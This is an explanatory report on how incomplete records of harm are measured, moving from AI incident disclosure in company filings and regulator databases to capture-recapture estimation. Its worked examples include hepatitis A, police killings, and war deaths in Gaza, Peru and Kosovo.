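| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Neither the annual report before the accident nor the one after it mentioned any harm from AI.

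Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The gap was similar within individual companies, so differences between companies do not fully explain it. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of such an incident at the same company, so the fall was not mainly due to companies learning from their own failures. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added AI warnings at about the same time.

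The 50% figure depends on how closely a warning has to match the incident. If a mention of any AI harm is enough, the share with no disclosure drops to 26%. A stricter test would raise the figure, because nearly half of the matches the researchers sampled relied on general sentences, such as Microsoft's statement that AI algorithms may be flawed.

The bigger problem for estimating error rates is that a warning about a type of risk is not a record of a specific case. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is a rough estimate of the probability that company filings record an incident, and it is probably too high, because a company has more reason to mention an incident that is already public. Filings therefore add very little to R. The study also excludes companies that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any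 registered company except Alphabet.

### Reports to a regulator

A regulator can demand reports of incidents that no journalist has heard about. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through a public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers, distributors and facilities such as hospitals must report certain problems, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Surgeons control these robots, so the reports reveal little about AI, but they show what a compulsory system collects.

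Of the 10,624 reports, 8,061 concerned malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. A news database would have missed most of the malfunctions, since newspapers seldom report a broken instrument that hurts nobody. About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, so the FDA relies largely on companies to describe failures of their own products. The researchers also found 160 reports that described an injury to a patient but were not labeled as injuries.

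Even a legal duty to report does not bring r close to 1, because a manufacturer cannot report a fault that the hospital never mentions. In 1986, before hospitals had to report, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Alemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that problems are still under-reported in MAUDE but do not estimate the rate, and they treat their counts as minimums.

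The surgical robots' manufacturer published the number of operations, about 1.74 million from 2007 to 2013, which made it possible to calculate rates. Reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013. Either the robots broke down more often without hurting more people, or the company began to report a larger share of the minor faults.

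### Comparing systems by their mix of reports

For most AI systems, outsiders do not know E, the number of uses. Drug regulators similarly receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took the drug. They sometimes use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of reports on different products instead of the number of reports. Suppose a database contains 200 reports on system A and 1,000 on all other systems.

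| | Injury | Other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The ratio divides the share of injuries among the reports on A by the share among the reports on the others:

proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 200) / (50 / 1,000) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

A report on system A is three times as likely to involve an injury as a report on other systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis suggested that regulators look more closely at a drug when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. System A meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 25.

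One advantage of the ratio is that general publicity does not affect it. If news coverage doubles every kind of report on A, there will be 60 injuries among 400 reports and the ratio will still be 3.

But the ratio is a signal, or reason to investigate, rather than a rate of harm, because it does not include E. If people use A as often as all the other systems combined, A has fewer injury reports per use (30 against 50) despite its ratio of 3. The ratio also depends on the number of harmless reports. If the maker of A fixes a trivial fault that accounted for 100 of the 170 other reports, the ratio doubles to 6 although A injures just as many people as before. Publicity about injuries alone can also distort the ratio. If a lawsuit doubles the injury reports on A and changes nothing else, the ratio rises to 5.2.

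The number of operations is also available for surgical robots, so their data show how misleading the ratio can be. The table uses Alemzadeh and colleagues' figures for 2007 to 2013.

| | Mainly heart, chest, head and neck surgery | Gynaecology, urology and general surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 74,709 | 1,661,891 |
| Reports of all kinds | 447 | 5,209 |
| Injury reports | 68 | 1,188 |
| Injuries as a share of reports | 15.2% | 22.8% |
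| Injury reports per 100,000 operations | 91.0 | 71.5 |

The proportional reporting ratio for heart, chest, head and neck surgery is 0.67, which makes it look safer. Per operation, however, it had 27% more injury reports, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. The two measures disagree because this group produced almost twice as many reports of every kind per operation. In general,

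ratio of reported injury rates = proportional reporting ratio × (reports per use of A / reports per use of the others).

An analyst cannot calculate the last factor without E. The proportional reporting ratio for deaths is 4.8, which is in the right direction but only about half the ratio of death rates per operation, 9.2.

### What the law requires

To screen AI systems this way, outsiders would need a large set of reports that one authority collects under consistent rules and publishes. The main laws on AI incidents do not provide such a set.

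| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State emergency office |
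| New York RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | State authorities |

The EU rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules on high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, welfare and hiring, were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

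None of these laws requires authorities to publish the individual reports. California's emergency office must publish an annual summary from 2027, but only with anonymous, aggregated information. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU authorities have no duty to combine their reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They found no other jurisdiction with incident-reporting rules specifically for AI as of May 2026. Older industry-specific rules cover some AI products, such as medical devices and, in the US, automated cars, whose makers and operators must report certain crashes.

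A mistaken police stop or a wrongly refused insurance claim falls far below the thresholds in California and New York. The EU Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as AI targeting aids.

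## Estimating unrecorded cases from two overlapping lists

Every list of harms is incomplete, whether volunteers, companies or regulators compile it. When two lists cover the same kind of harm, analysts can use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from both. The name comes from biologists, who first used the method to count animals. In the 1890s the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen applied it to plaice in a fjord. A biologist tags the fish in one catch, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If a tenth of the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

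An analyst can treat the first list of harms as the tagged catch. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses some claims. A regulator's complaint file (list A) contains 120 of these refusals, a patients' charity's records (list B) contain 90, and 30 are on both lists. So 90 cases are only on list A, 60 are only on list B, and the two lists together contain 180 distinct cases.

One-third of the charity's cases (30 of 90) are also in the regulator's file. If the regulator is just as likely to have heard of the cases that the charity does not know about, its file contains about one-third of all wrongful refusals, and the total is three times 120, or 360. Let A and B be the number of cases on each list, M the number on both and H, as before, the true number of harms. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

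H ≈ A × B / M = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360.

About 180 refusals are therefore on neither list. The recording probability r is 180 / 360, or 50%, for the two lists together, 33% for list A alone, and 25% for list B alone.

### Chance error and Chapman's correction

The number of matches is partly luck. With 25 matches instead of 30 the estimate would be 432, and with 35 it would be 309. Five matches too few raise it by 72, while five too many lower it by only 51. Lincoln-Petersen estimates therefore tend to be too high on average, especially when there are few matches, and with no matches at all the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction, which dates from 1951, removes most of this bias:

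H ≈ (A + 1)(B + 1) / (M + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 / 31 − 1 ≈ 354.

The variance of this estimate is approximately

(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − M)(B − M) / [(M + 1)²(M + 2)] = 121 × 91 × 90 × 60 / (31² × 32) ≈ 1,934.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 44. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 354 gives a 95% interval of 268 to 440.

Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues (2018) used the same formulas in *Hepatitis A surveillance* to check how many hepatitis A cases reached the health authorities in Catalonia. Doctors had reported 547 cases and laboratories 216, with 105 on both lists. The estimated total was 1,121, with an interval of 985 to 1,258, so the two systems together had recorded about 59% of cases.

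The interval is less reliable for short lists. If the insurance lists had 12 and 9 cases with 3 in common, Chapman's formula would give a total of about 32 and an interval of 13 to 50. But the lists would already contain 18 distinct cases, so the total could not be as low as 13.

### What the estimate assumes

Even with long lists, the interval allows only for chance. The estimate also depends on several assumptions about how the lists came about.

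| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | The lists cover different periods or places | Usually too high |
| Only genuine cases | One list includes cases that do not belong | Too high |
| Correct matching | The analyst misses true matches | Too high |
| | The analyst links different cases | Too low |
| Independent lists | Being on one list makes being on the other more likely | Too low |
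| | Being on one list makes being on the other less likely | Too high |
| Equal chance of being recorded | The same cases are easy for both lists to find | Too low |
| | Cases that are easy for one list are hard for the other | Too high |

A closed population is one that nobody joins or leaves between the two counts. Biologists have trouble assuming this because fish die and swim away, but a set of past harms does not change. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022), in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, make this point about victims of wars and terrorist attacks. The analyst still has to check that both lists cover the same period, place and type of harm. Suppose 400 harms occur evenly over a year. One list covers January to September, the other covers April to December, and each records half the harms in its period. Each list will have 150 cases, and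 50 cases will be on both, which gives an estimate of 450 harms instead of 400.

False cases usually raise the estimate too, because they add to one list without adding to the overlap. If 20 of the regulator's 120 complaints are about refusals that were correct, and none of these are on the charity's list, the estimate should be 100 × 90 / 30, or 300, instead of 360.

Errors can be much larger when some cases are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 operations and 300 cheap prescriptions. Each list records 80% of the operations, because patients fight hard for them, but only 10% of the prescriptions. Each list then has 110 cases, with 67 on both, and the estimate is 181 when the true total is 400. The estimate is too low because a case on one list is probably an operation, and so is likely to be on the other, even though neither list influenced the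 other.

One remedy is to estimate each group separately. Here that gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 operations and 30 × 30 / 3 = 300 prescriptions, which are the correct totals. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) note in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* that it would also be enough if one of the two lists were equally likely to include every case. But an analyst can only separate cases by characteristics that the lists record. Patients who never find out that an AI system refused their claim have no chance of being on either list, so no grouping will bring them into the estimate.

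In the Catalan data, children's cases had a higher chance of being recorded, since both doctors and laboratories recorded a larger share of them than of adults' cases. Carmona and colleagues estimated 393 cases among under-15s and 959 among everyone older, a total of 1,352, which is 21% more than their overall estimate. Some of that gap could be due to chance, since the interval for the older group runs from 687 to 1,232. Their statistical model, which accounted for age and several other characteristics, gave 1,120, so it is unclear how much the unequal recording mattered.

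### Matching records

Two lists can give a good estimate when the records are easy to match. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) studied deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had 171 deaths, the mortality register had 141, and 98 were on both, which gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. The two registers contained 214 distinct deaths, so the estimate implied that 32 were missing from both. Two compensation registers contained exactly 32 more.

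The exact agreement was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate's list with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and there may have been deaths that none of the four registers recorded. Still, the researchers could match records almost perfectly because every permanent resident of Norway has an identification number.

Outsiders who collect reports of harm from closed systems seldom have anything like that. The regulator's file may list a "Jon Smith" whose claim failed on 3 March, while the charity's lists a "John Smyth" turned down in early spring. If the analyst finds only 20 of the 30 true matches between the insurance lists, the estimated total rises from 360 to 540. In general, finding a share s of the true matches multiplies the estimate by 1/s. Adding ten false matches to the 30 true ones would lower the estimate from 360 to 270. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology,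 and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) compares matches missed because of typing errors with tags that fall off animals.

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, where they estimated how many people US police killed in 2015. They compared The Counted, a list that The Guardian compiled mainly from local news, with official death records. First they made the definitions comparable, for example by removing killings that officers had committed in domestic disputes. Then they searched the death records for each name on the newspaper's list. They counted a record as a match if it had the same first name, a similar surname, a birth year within one year, and a consistent date and state of death.

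They could not find 95 of the newspaper's 1,086 deaths in the death records. The records attributed about 45% of the deaths they did find to police, so they assumed the same share for the missing 95 and added 43 to the overlap. This gave 487 deaths on both lists and an estimated total of 1,166. If they had treated all 95 as absent from the official list of police killings, the overlap would have been 444 and the total about 1,279.

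An analyst can also correct the overlap for matching errors:

true matches = links found × share of links that are correct / share of true matches found.

If all 20 links between the insurance lists are correct but the matching rule finds only two-thirds of true matches, the corrected overlap is 30 and the estimate returns to 360. Researchers normally measure the share of links that are correct and the share of true matches found by checking a random sample of record pairs by hand. For large government databases, Dasylva and colleagues developed a less laborious method that infers the errors from how many links each record has. With only a few hundred cases, an analyst can read every plausible pair.

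AI incident databases are harder to match because an entry does not always describe a single event. The OECD monitor includes trend pieces, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. An entry in one database may therefore correspond to three in the other, or to none.

Researchers can also treat the sources cited in a single database, such as newspapers and police statements, as separate lists. But according to *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), a study of deaths at sea, the overlap between sources will look too small if the database notes only the first source or two for each event. The AI Incident Database could have the same problem, since its editors need only one adequate source to accept an entry.

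### Dependence between the lists

The charity in the insurance example may help its clients complain to the regulator, which would make a refusal on one list more likely to be on the other. It could also be less likely, because people who get their money back through the regulator have little reason to contact a charity.

The odds ratio, θ, measures this dependence. Among the regulator's cases, the odds of also being on the charity's list are 30 to 90. Among all other cases they are 60 to U, where U is the unknown number on neither list. Dividing the first odds by the second gives θ = 30 × U / (90 × 60), and therefore

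U = θ × 90 × 60 / 30 = 180 × θ.

| θ | Unrecorded cases | Estimated total | Recording probability, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 270 | 67% |
| 1 (independent lists) | 180 | 360 | 50% |
| 3 | 540 | 720 | 25% |

Two lists are not enough to estimate θ, because every value of θ fits the three counts (30, 90 and 60) perfectly but gives a different total. Longer lists would not solve this problem. If both lists and their overlap were ten times as long, the 95% interval would narrow from about 24% either side of the estimate to 8%, but moving θ from 1 to 3 would still double the total.

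Carmona and colleagues overlooked this limit when they calculated an odds ratio of 0.99 for the Catalan lists and took it as confirmation that the lists were independent. They had estimated the number of unrecorded cases by assuming independence, so the ratio was bound to be close to 1. It differs from 1 only because they used Chapman's correction.

Analysts can sometimes borrow a value of θ from similar lists elsewhere. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two national lists of killings by police from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011. There were 1,681 deaths on both lists, 1,939 only on the first and 1,704 only on the second. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated a total of 7,427 deaths, or 928 a year. Ball and Lum, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called this a "bare minimum" in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* (2015). Many states had found deaths for the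 first list only through the media, and well-publicised deaths were probably more likely to be on the second list too.

Lum and Ball then estimated how large the effect might be in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015). They used data on killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists and could estimate the dependence between pairs. The share of pairs that were positively dependent ranged from 68% in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. When they applied the same levels of dependence to the American lists, they estimated about 10,000 deaths, or 1,250 a year, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4.

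The Guardian's list of 1,086 deaths in 2015 offers some support for a figure higher than 928. The comparison is rough, because the years and definitions differ and the bureau's figures leave out the roughly 30% of jurisdictions that did not report. Borrowing θ is riskier for AI systems. A value of 2.4 would put the insurer's total at about 610, but that value comes from lists of wartime killings, which are a poor guide to how people complain about insurance.

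Dependence matters less when the lists are nearly complete. If the two lists in Feldman and colleagues' data were independent, only about 44 deaths were missing from both. Both lists relied partly on information from the police, so θ may well have been above 1, but even a θ of 3 would raise the estimated total by just 8%, from 1,166 to 1,255.

An analyst who has no good value of θ to borrow can use a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn limits on θ into limits on the total, and how to widen them for chance error. In the insurance example, a θ between 1 and 3 gives a total between 360 and 720, before allowing for chance. If the analyst can say only that the dependence is positive, the minimum is 360 and there is no maximum. An analyst comparing the two main AI incident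 databases can probably set only a minimum, since a harm that makes headlines is likely to be in both. With a third list, the analyst could estimate some of the dependence, as researchers have done for deaths in Gaza.

A random sample avoids the problem. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined existing reports of breast cancer that had returned with a review of medical records for 200 patients drawn at random from a cancer registry. Whether a patient was in the sample did not depend on whether anyone had reported her case. For the insurer, a regulator could review a random tenth of all refused claims. If the review found 24 wrongful refusals that were not in the complaint file, the estimated total would be 120 + 24 / 0.1, or 360, with no assumption about who complains. An outsider could not draw that sample without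 the insurer's list of refused claims.

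## Capture-recapture with more lists, and how well it works

With two lists, an analyst has to guess how strongly one depends on the other, but a third list provides some evidence. Suppose a group of hospitals keeps its own file of 240 wrongly refused claims (list C), and the analyst matches it to the regulator's complaint file (list A) and the charity's records (list B). Each wrongful refusal falls into one of eight cells, depending on which lists it appears on. The analyst can count seven of them, but not the cell for refusals that appear on no list.

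| | On A and B | On A, not B | On B, not A | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Not on C | 20 | 60 | 40 | unknown |

The lists contain 360 distinct cases. The two-list formula gives a total of 360 from A and B, but 720 from A and C (120 × 240 / 40) and from B and C (90 × 240 / 30). Most likely, A and B overlap more than independent lists would.

The analyst can now measure this dependence among the hospitals' cases. Of these, 180 are on neither A nor B, so θ, the odds ratio for A and B, is 10 × 180 / (30 × 20) = 3. If θ is also 3 among the cases the hospitals don't know about, the empty cell should contain 3 × 60 × 40 / 20 = 360 cases, and the total is 720.

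### Log-linear models

A log-linear model expresses the same reasoning as an equation. Let a be 1 for cases on list A and 0 for all others, and define b and c in the same way. The expected number of cases in a cell, m, is then

log m = u + u₁a + u₂b + u₃c + u₁₂ab + u₁₃ac + u₂₃bc + u₁₂₃abc.

The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ reflect how many cases each list records. The next three are interaction terms, which allow for dependence between pairs of lists. Here u₁₂ is the logarithm of θ, or about 1.1, and the other two are zero because C is independent of both A and B. The empty cell has a = b = c = 0, so the expected number of unrecorded cases is eᵘ.

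The equation has eight unknown terms and the analyst has seven counts, so one term has to come from an assumption. The usual choice is to set the highest interaction, u₁₂₃, to zero. This means that θ for any two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third. The number of unrecorded cases is then the product of the four counts for cases on one or three lists, divided by the product of the three counts for cases on exactly two:

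10 × 60 × 40 × 180 / (20 × 30 × 20) = 360.

There is no way to test this assumption with these data. Perhaps the charity sends patients to the regulator mainly when no hospital is contesting the refusal. In that case θ might be 6 rather than 3 among the cases the hospitals missed, and the total would be 1,080. If θ were 1.5 among those cases, the total would be 540. Both totals fit the seven counts perfectly.

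The other interactions are partly testable. Three lists allow eight standard models, ranging from no interactions to interactions between all three pairs. A model with fewer terms gives an estimate with less random error, but the estimate is biased if the model leaves out an interaction that matters. Treating all three insurance lists as independent gives a total of about 635, but if they were independent, counts this far from the model's predictions would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. Adding the interaction between A and B raises the estimate to 720 and fits the counts perfectly.

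Analysts often compare models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each estimated term to a measure of how badly the model fits. When several models have similar scores, analysts can average their estimates instead of picking one. A common method gives each model a weight proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the difference between its AIC and the lowest one. If the model with the lowest AIC gives a total of 700 and a second model, with an AIC 2 points higher, gives 1,000, the weights are 73% and 27% and the weighted average is 781.

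Averaging over models accounts for uncertainty about which pairs of lists are dependent, but not for uncertainty about the highest-order interaction if every model sets it to zero. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that researchers too often confuse these two problems. They recommend keeping all the interactions that the data can estimate, accepting the wider interval, and defending the one untestable assumption from knowledge of how the lists came about. If no such assumption is defensible, they recommend publishing no estimate.

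### Deaths in Gaza

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists to estimate how many people died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The first was the Gaza health ministry's list of deaths reported by hospitals. The second came from an online form that the ministry opened in January 2024, after the pre-war system for registering deaths broke down. According to the NZ Herald, the form asked Palestinians inside and outside Gaza for each victim's name, age, national ID number and place of death. The researchers compiled the third list by hand from obituaries on social media.

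ID numbers make it easier to match the two ministry lists. Obituaries don't always include the same details, and any matches the researchers missed would have made the estimate too high. After filling in missing values statistically, they fitted several models that allowed different dependencies between the lists and included characteristics that affected a person's chance of being listed. The models' average estimate was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. This total includes fighters, whose number the study did not estimate.

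The ministry had recorded 37,877 deaths by the end of June, or 59% of the estimate, so its list missed 41%. The estimate was 70% higher than the official count, since 64,260 / 37,877 is 1.70, but many news reports got this percentage wrong. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald wrote that the estimate was about 41% higher, and The Guardian's headline, *Gaza death toll 40% higher than official number, Lancet study finds* (2025), has a similar mistake. Adding 41% to the official count gives about 53,400, which is below the study's whole interval.

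The main criticism is that the lists are not independent. Two of the three came from the ministry, and people with internet access were presumably more likely both to fill in the form and to post an obituary. eRaider, a website critical of the study, gives figures of 7,581 deaths from the form and 3,190 from obituaries, with 548 on both. The two-list formula turns these into 44,130 deaths, far below the final estimate. Moderate dependence between the lists could explain the gap, since a θ of about 1.6 would raise the two-list figure to 64,260. The researchers' models allowed for such dependence, but their estimates varied, and the 95% intervals of the plausible models together spanned 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

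The chance of being recorded also seems to have changed during the war. Airwars had found 75% of publicly reported victims from the first three weeks on the ministry's list, according to *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, its page about the study. Over the nine months, Jamaluddine and colleagues found only 54% of the people in their obituaries (1,721 of 3,190) on the list. The two groups collected names differently, but one would expect the share to fall as hospitals stopped working.

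Some deaths may have had no chance of appearing on any list. If an air strike killed a whole family and buried them under rubble, the bodies would not have reached a hospital, and there might have been no close relative left to fill in the form or write an obituary. A capture-recapture model cannot detect such cases, so the estimate may be too low.

Other critics think the ministry inflated its figures for political reasons, which would raise the estimate too. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a later paper on deaths in Gaza, reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. Patrick Ball, who had used capture-recapture in several other wars and had no part in the study, called the result "a good estimate".

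### A household survey as a check

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, used a household survey, which does not depend on lists of the dead. Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They first asked who had been living in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder for respondents to add dead cousins or neighbours to the household later. The households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently.

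| | Capture-recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% interval | 55,298 to 78,525 | 63,600 to 86,800 |
| Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Share recorded (r) | 59% | 65% |
| Range of r from the interval | 48% to 68% | 57% to 77% |

The totals cover different periods, so the best comparison is between the shares of deaths recorded, which are similar. Between the two end dates, however, the estimated total rose by about 10,900 and the ministry's count by about 11,200. Taken literally, this would mean the ministry recorded every death in the second half of 2024, which is hard to believe. The capture-recapture estimate may be somewhat too high, the survey's may be too low, or the ministry may have been adding people who had died earlier. The intervals are wide enough to allow for any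 of these explanations.

The percentage error reappeared in coverage of the survey. Middle East Eye's *Gaza death toll was a third higher than official figures* put the true figure about 35% above the official one. The estimate was actually 53% above the official count, and the 35% is how far the official count fell below the estimate.

The survey's interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people who had fled from those areas. Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher death rates among those who stayed could raise the total by 7% to 27%. The survey also missed households with no surviving member aged 16 or over, because nobody could report for them. The estimate treats all of the about 12,200 missing people as alive.

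There are also reasons to think the estimate may be too high. One of the ten interview teams recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving that team out lowers the total to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues found that it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Its supervised and unsupervised interviews showed no discrepancies. This makes invented deaths less likely, but the sample could still have included too many of these areas and shelters.

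Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin pressed this point in a letter to the journal, announced in BFHU's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*. A critic's article in The Jewish Chronicle says that two teams reported unusually high mortality and unusually small households. One team's households averaged 2.8 people, 19% of them children, whereas the average in Gaza is 5.5 people, about half of them children. Excluding the two teams' data lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, which brings the ministry's count within the margin of error. A drop of a fifth would still leave about 60,000 deaths, some 11,000 more than the ministry had recorded. The survey is therefore better evidence that the official count was too low than of the size of the shortfall.

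### Disputes over Peru and Kosovo

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture-recapture to estimate deaths in the war between the state and the Maoist Shining Path guerrillas from 1980 to 2000. Its six lists contained 21,951 distinct deaths, and in 2003 the commission estimated the total at 69,280. It also concluded that the guerrillas had killed more people than the state. This surprised many Peruvians, since the state was responsible for more than 90% of the deaths that human rights groups and the national ombudsman had documented.

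The commission's own list, compiled from its interviews, had 9,034 entries for victims of the guerrillas. The other five lists had about 700 between them, too few for a useful overlap in most regions. The commission's statisticians therefore estimated the deaths in each region caused by both sides together, then those caused by the state alone, and attributed the difference to the guerrillas.

Rendon (2012), in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties*, objected that merging such different groups makes the total too high, and compared it to merging raccoons with possums. Suppose a wood contains 100 of each. One set of traps catches 20% of the raccoons and 80% of the possums, and a second set does the reverse. Each set catches 100 animals, and 32 are caught by both, so the estimate for the two species together is 100 × 100 / 32, or about 312. Subtracting the 100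 raccoons leaves 212 possums, more than twice the true number. Rendon estimated deaths only where the lists overlapped enough, and arrived at about 28,000, 60% of them caused by the state.

Later evidence showed that this total was too low. The Peruvian government had separately compiled 20,468 names, which it published in 2006. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, matched these names to the older lists and found 34,962 distinct deaths, about 7,000 more than Rendon's estimate of all deaths, recorded and unrecorded.

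Rendon's revised analysis, published in 2019, had a similar problem. Ball explains in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the analysis used the 9 regions out of 59 with enough data and extended the results to the other 50, which were not necessarily similar. Rendon estimated that the guerrillas had 18,341 victims, fewer than the 19,636 recorded victims that *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), counted after assigning a likely perpetrator to records that named none. Unmatched records of the same person could have inflated HRDAG's count. But in a version without the assigned records, HRDAG calculated that at least 6,689 of the guerrillas' victims would have to be on both the old and new lists for Rendon's figure to be possible. It had found 4,091.

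Ruling out Rendon's totals doesn't prove that the commission's totals are right, and his objection to the subtraction is sound in principle. With the new names, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues no longer needed to subtract. They used a latent class model, which assumes that the dead belong to hidden groups and that members of a group have the same chance of appearing on a given list. To avoid steering the result, two of the three researchers ran the calculations and hid the results from the third, who decided how to subdivide the regions. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) later applied another method to Peru. That method assumed that the commission's list and the ombudsman's were independent after accounting for other characteristics.

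| Analysis | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth commission, 2003 | 69,280 | 61,007 to 77,551 |
| Rendon | about 28,000 | |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, no division into regions | 80,562 | 67,470 to 111,808 |
| The same, 26 regions, cautious starting assumption | 58,234 | 56,741 to 61,289 |
| The same, 26 regions, looser starting assumption | 65,958 | 61,462 to 75,387 |
| *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* | 69,970 | 64,528 to 75,413 |

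The estimates of 58,234 and 65,958 come from the same data and the same model, yet their intervals do not overlap. They differ only in what the researchers assumed about recording probabilities before looking at the data. The cautious version, which Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend, gives more weight to the possibility that the lists recorded a large share of each group, which lowers the estimated total. Under the looser assumption, the estimates for a few regions became far too large, and the researchers had to tighten the assumption there.

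Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues give a reason to distrust this kind of model. They prove that data from K lists can determine the total only if the model has at most K / 2 hidden groups, so seven lists allow up to three groups and three lists allow only one. The Peruvian model has no such limit, so they argue that its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues reply, in effect, that log-linear models were worse, because the deaths differed greatly in how likely each list was to record them and log-linear models fitted badly where this mattered most. For killings by the state in central Ayacucho, where the lists had 3,533 deaths, the log-linear model estimated 7,699 and the latent class model 4,367.

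The finding that the guerrillas killed more people than the state did has held up better than the estimated death toll. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put its probability at almost 100% under the cautious assumption and about 90% under the looser one. But all three had worked on the commission's original estimate, so their result is not independent confirmation.

In Kosovo, the choice of untestable assumption changed the total even more. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues re-examined four lists that together recorded 4,400 distinct civilian deaths between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Setting the highest-order interaction among the lists to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. With four lists, that assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to see how anyone could use knowledge of the war to judge whether it was reasonable.

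The researchers preferred to assume that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, because both groups had interviewed refugees from similar areas and neither had tried to include or exclude people who had already spoken to other projects. This assumption gives 9,691 deaths, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The estimate may be too low, because Human Rights Watch chose places to visit partly from reports of abuses that the American Bar Association could also have heard about. A θ of 1.25 between the two lists would raise the total to 11,588, and a θ of 1.43 would raise it to 12,942. Reaching 16,941 would require a θ of about 2.

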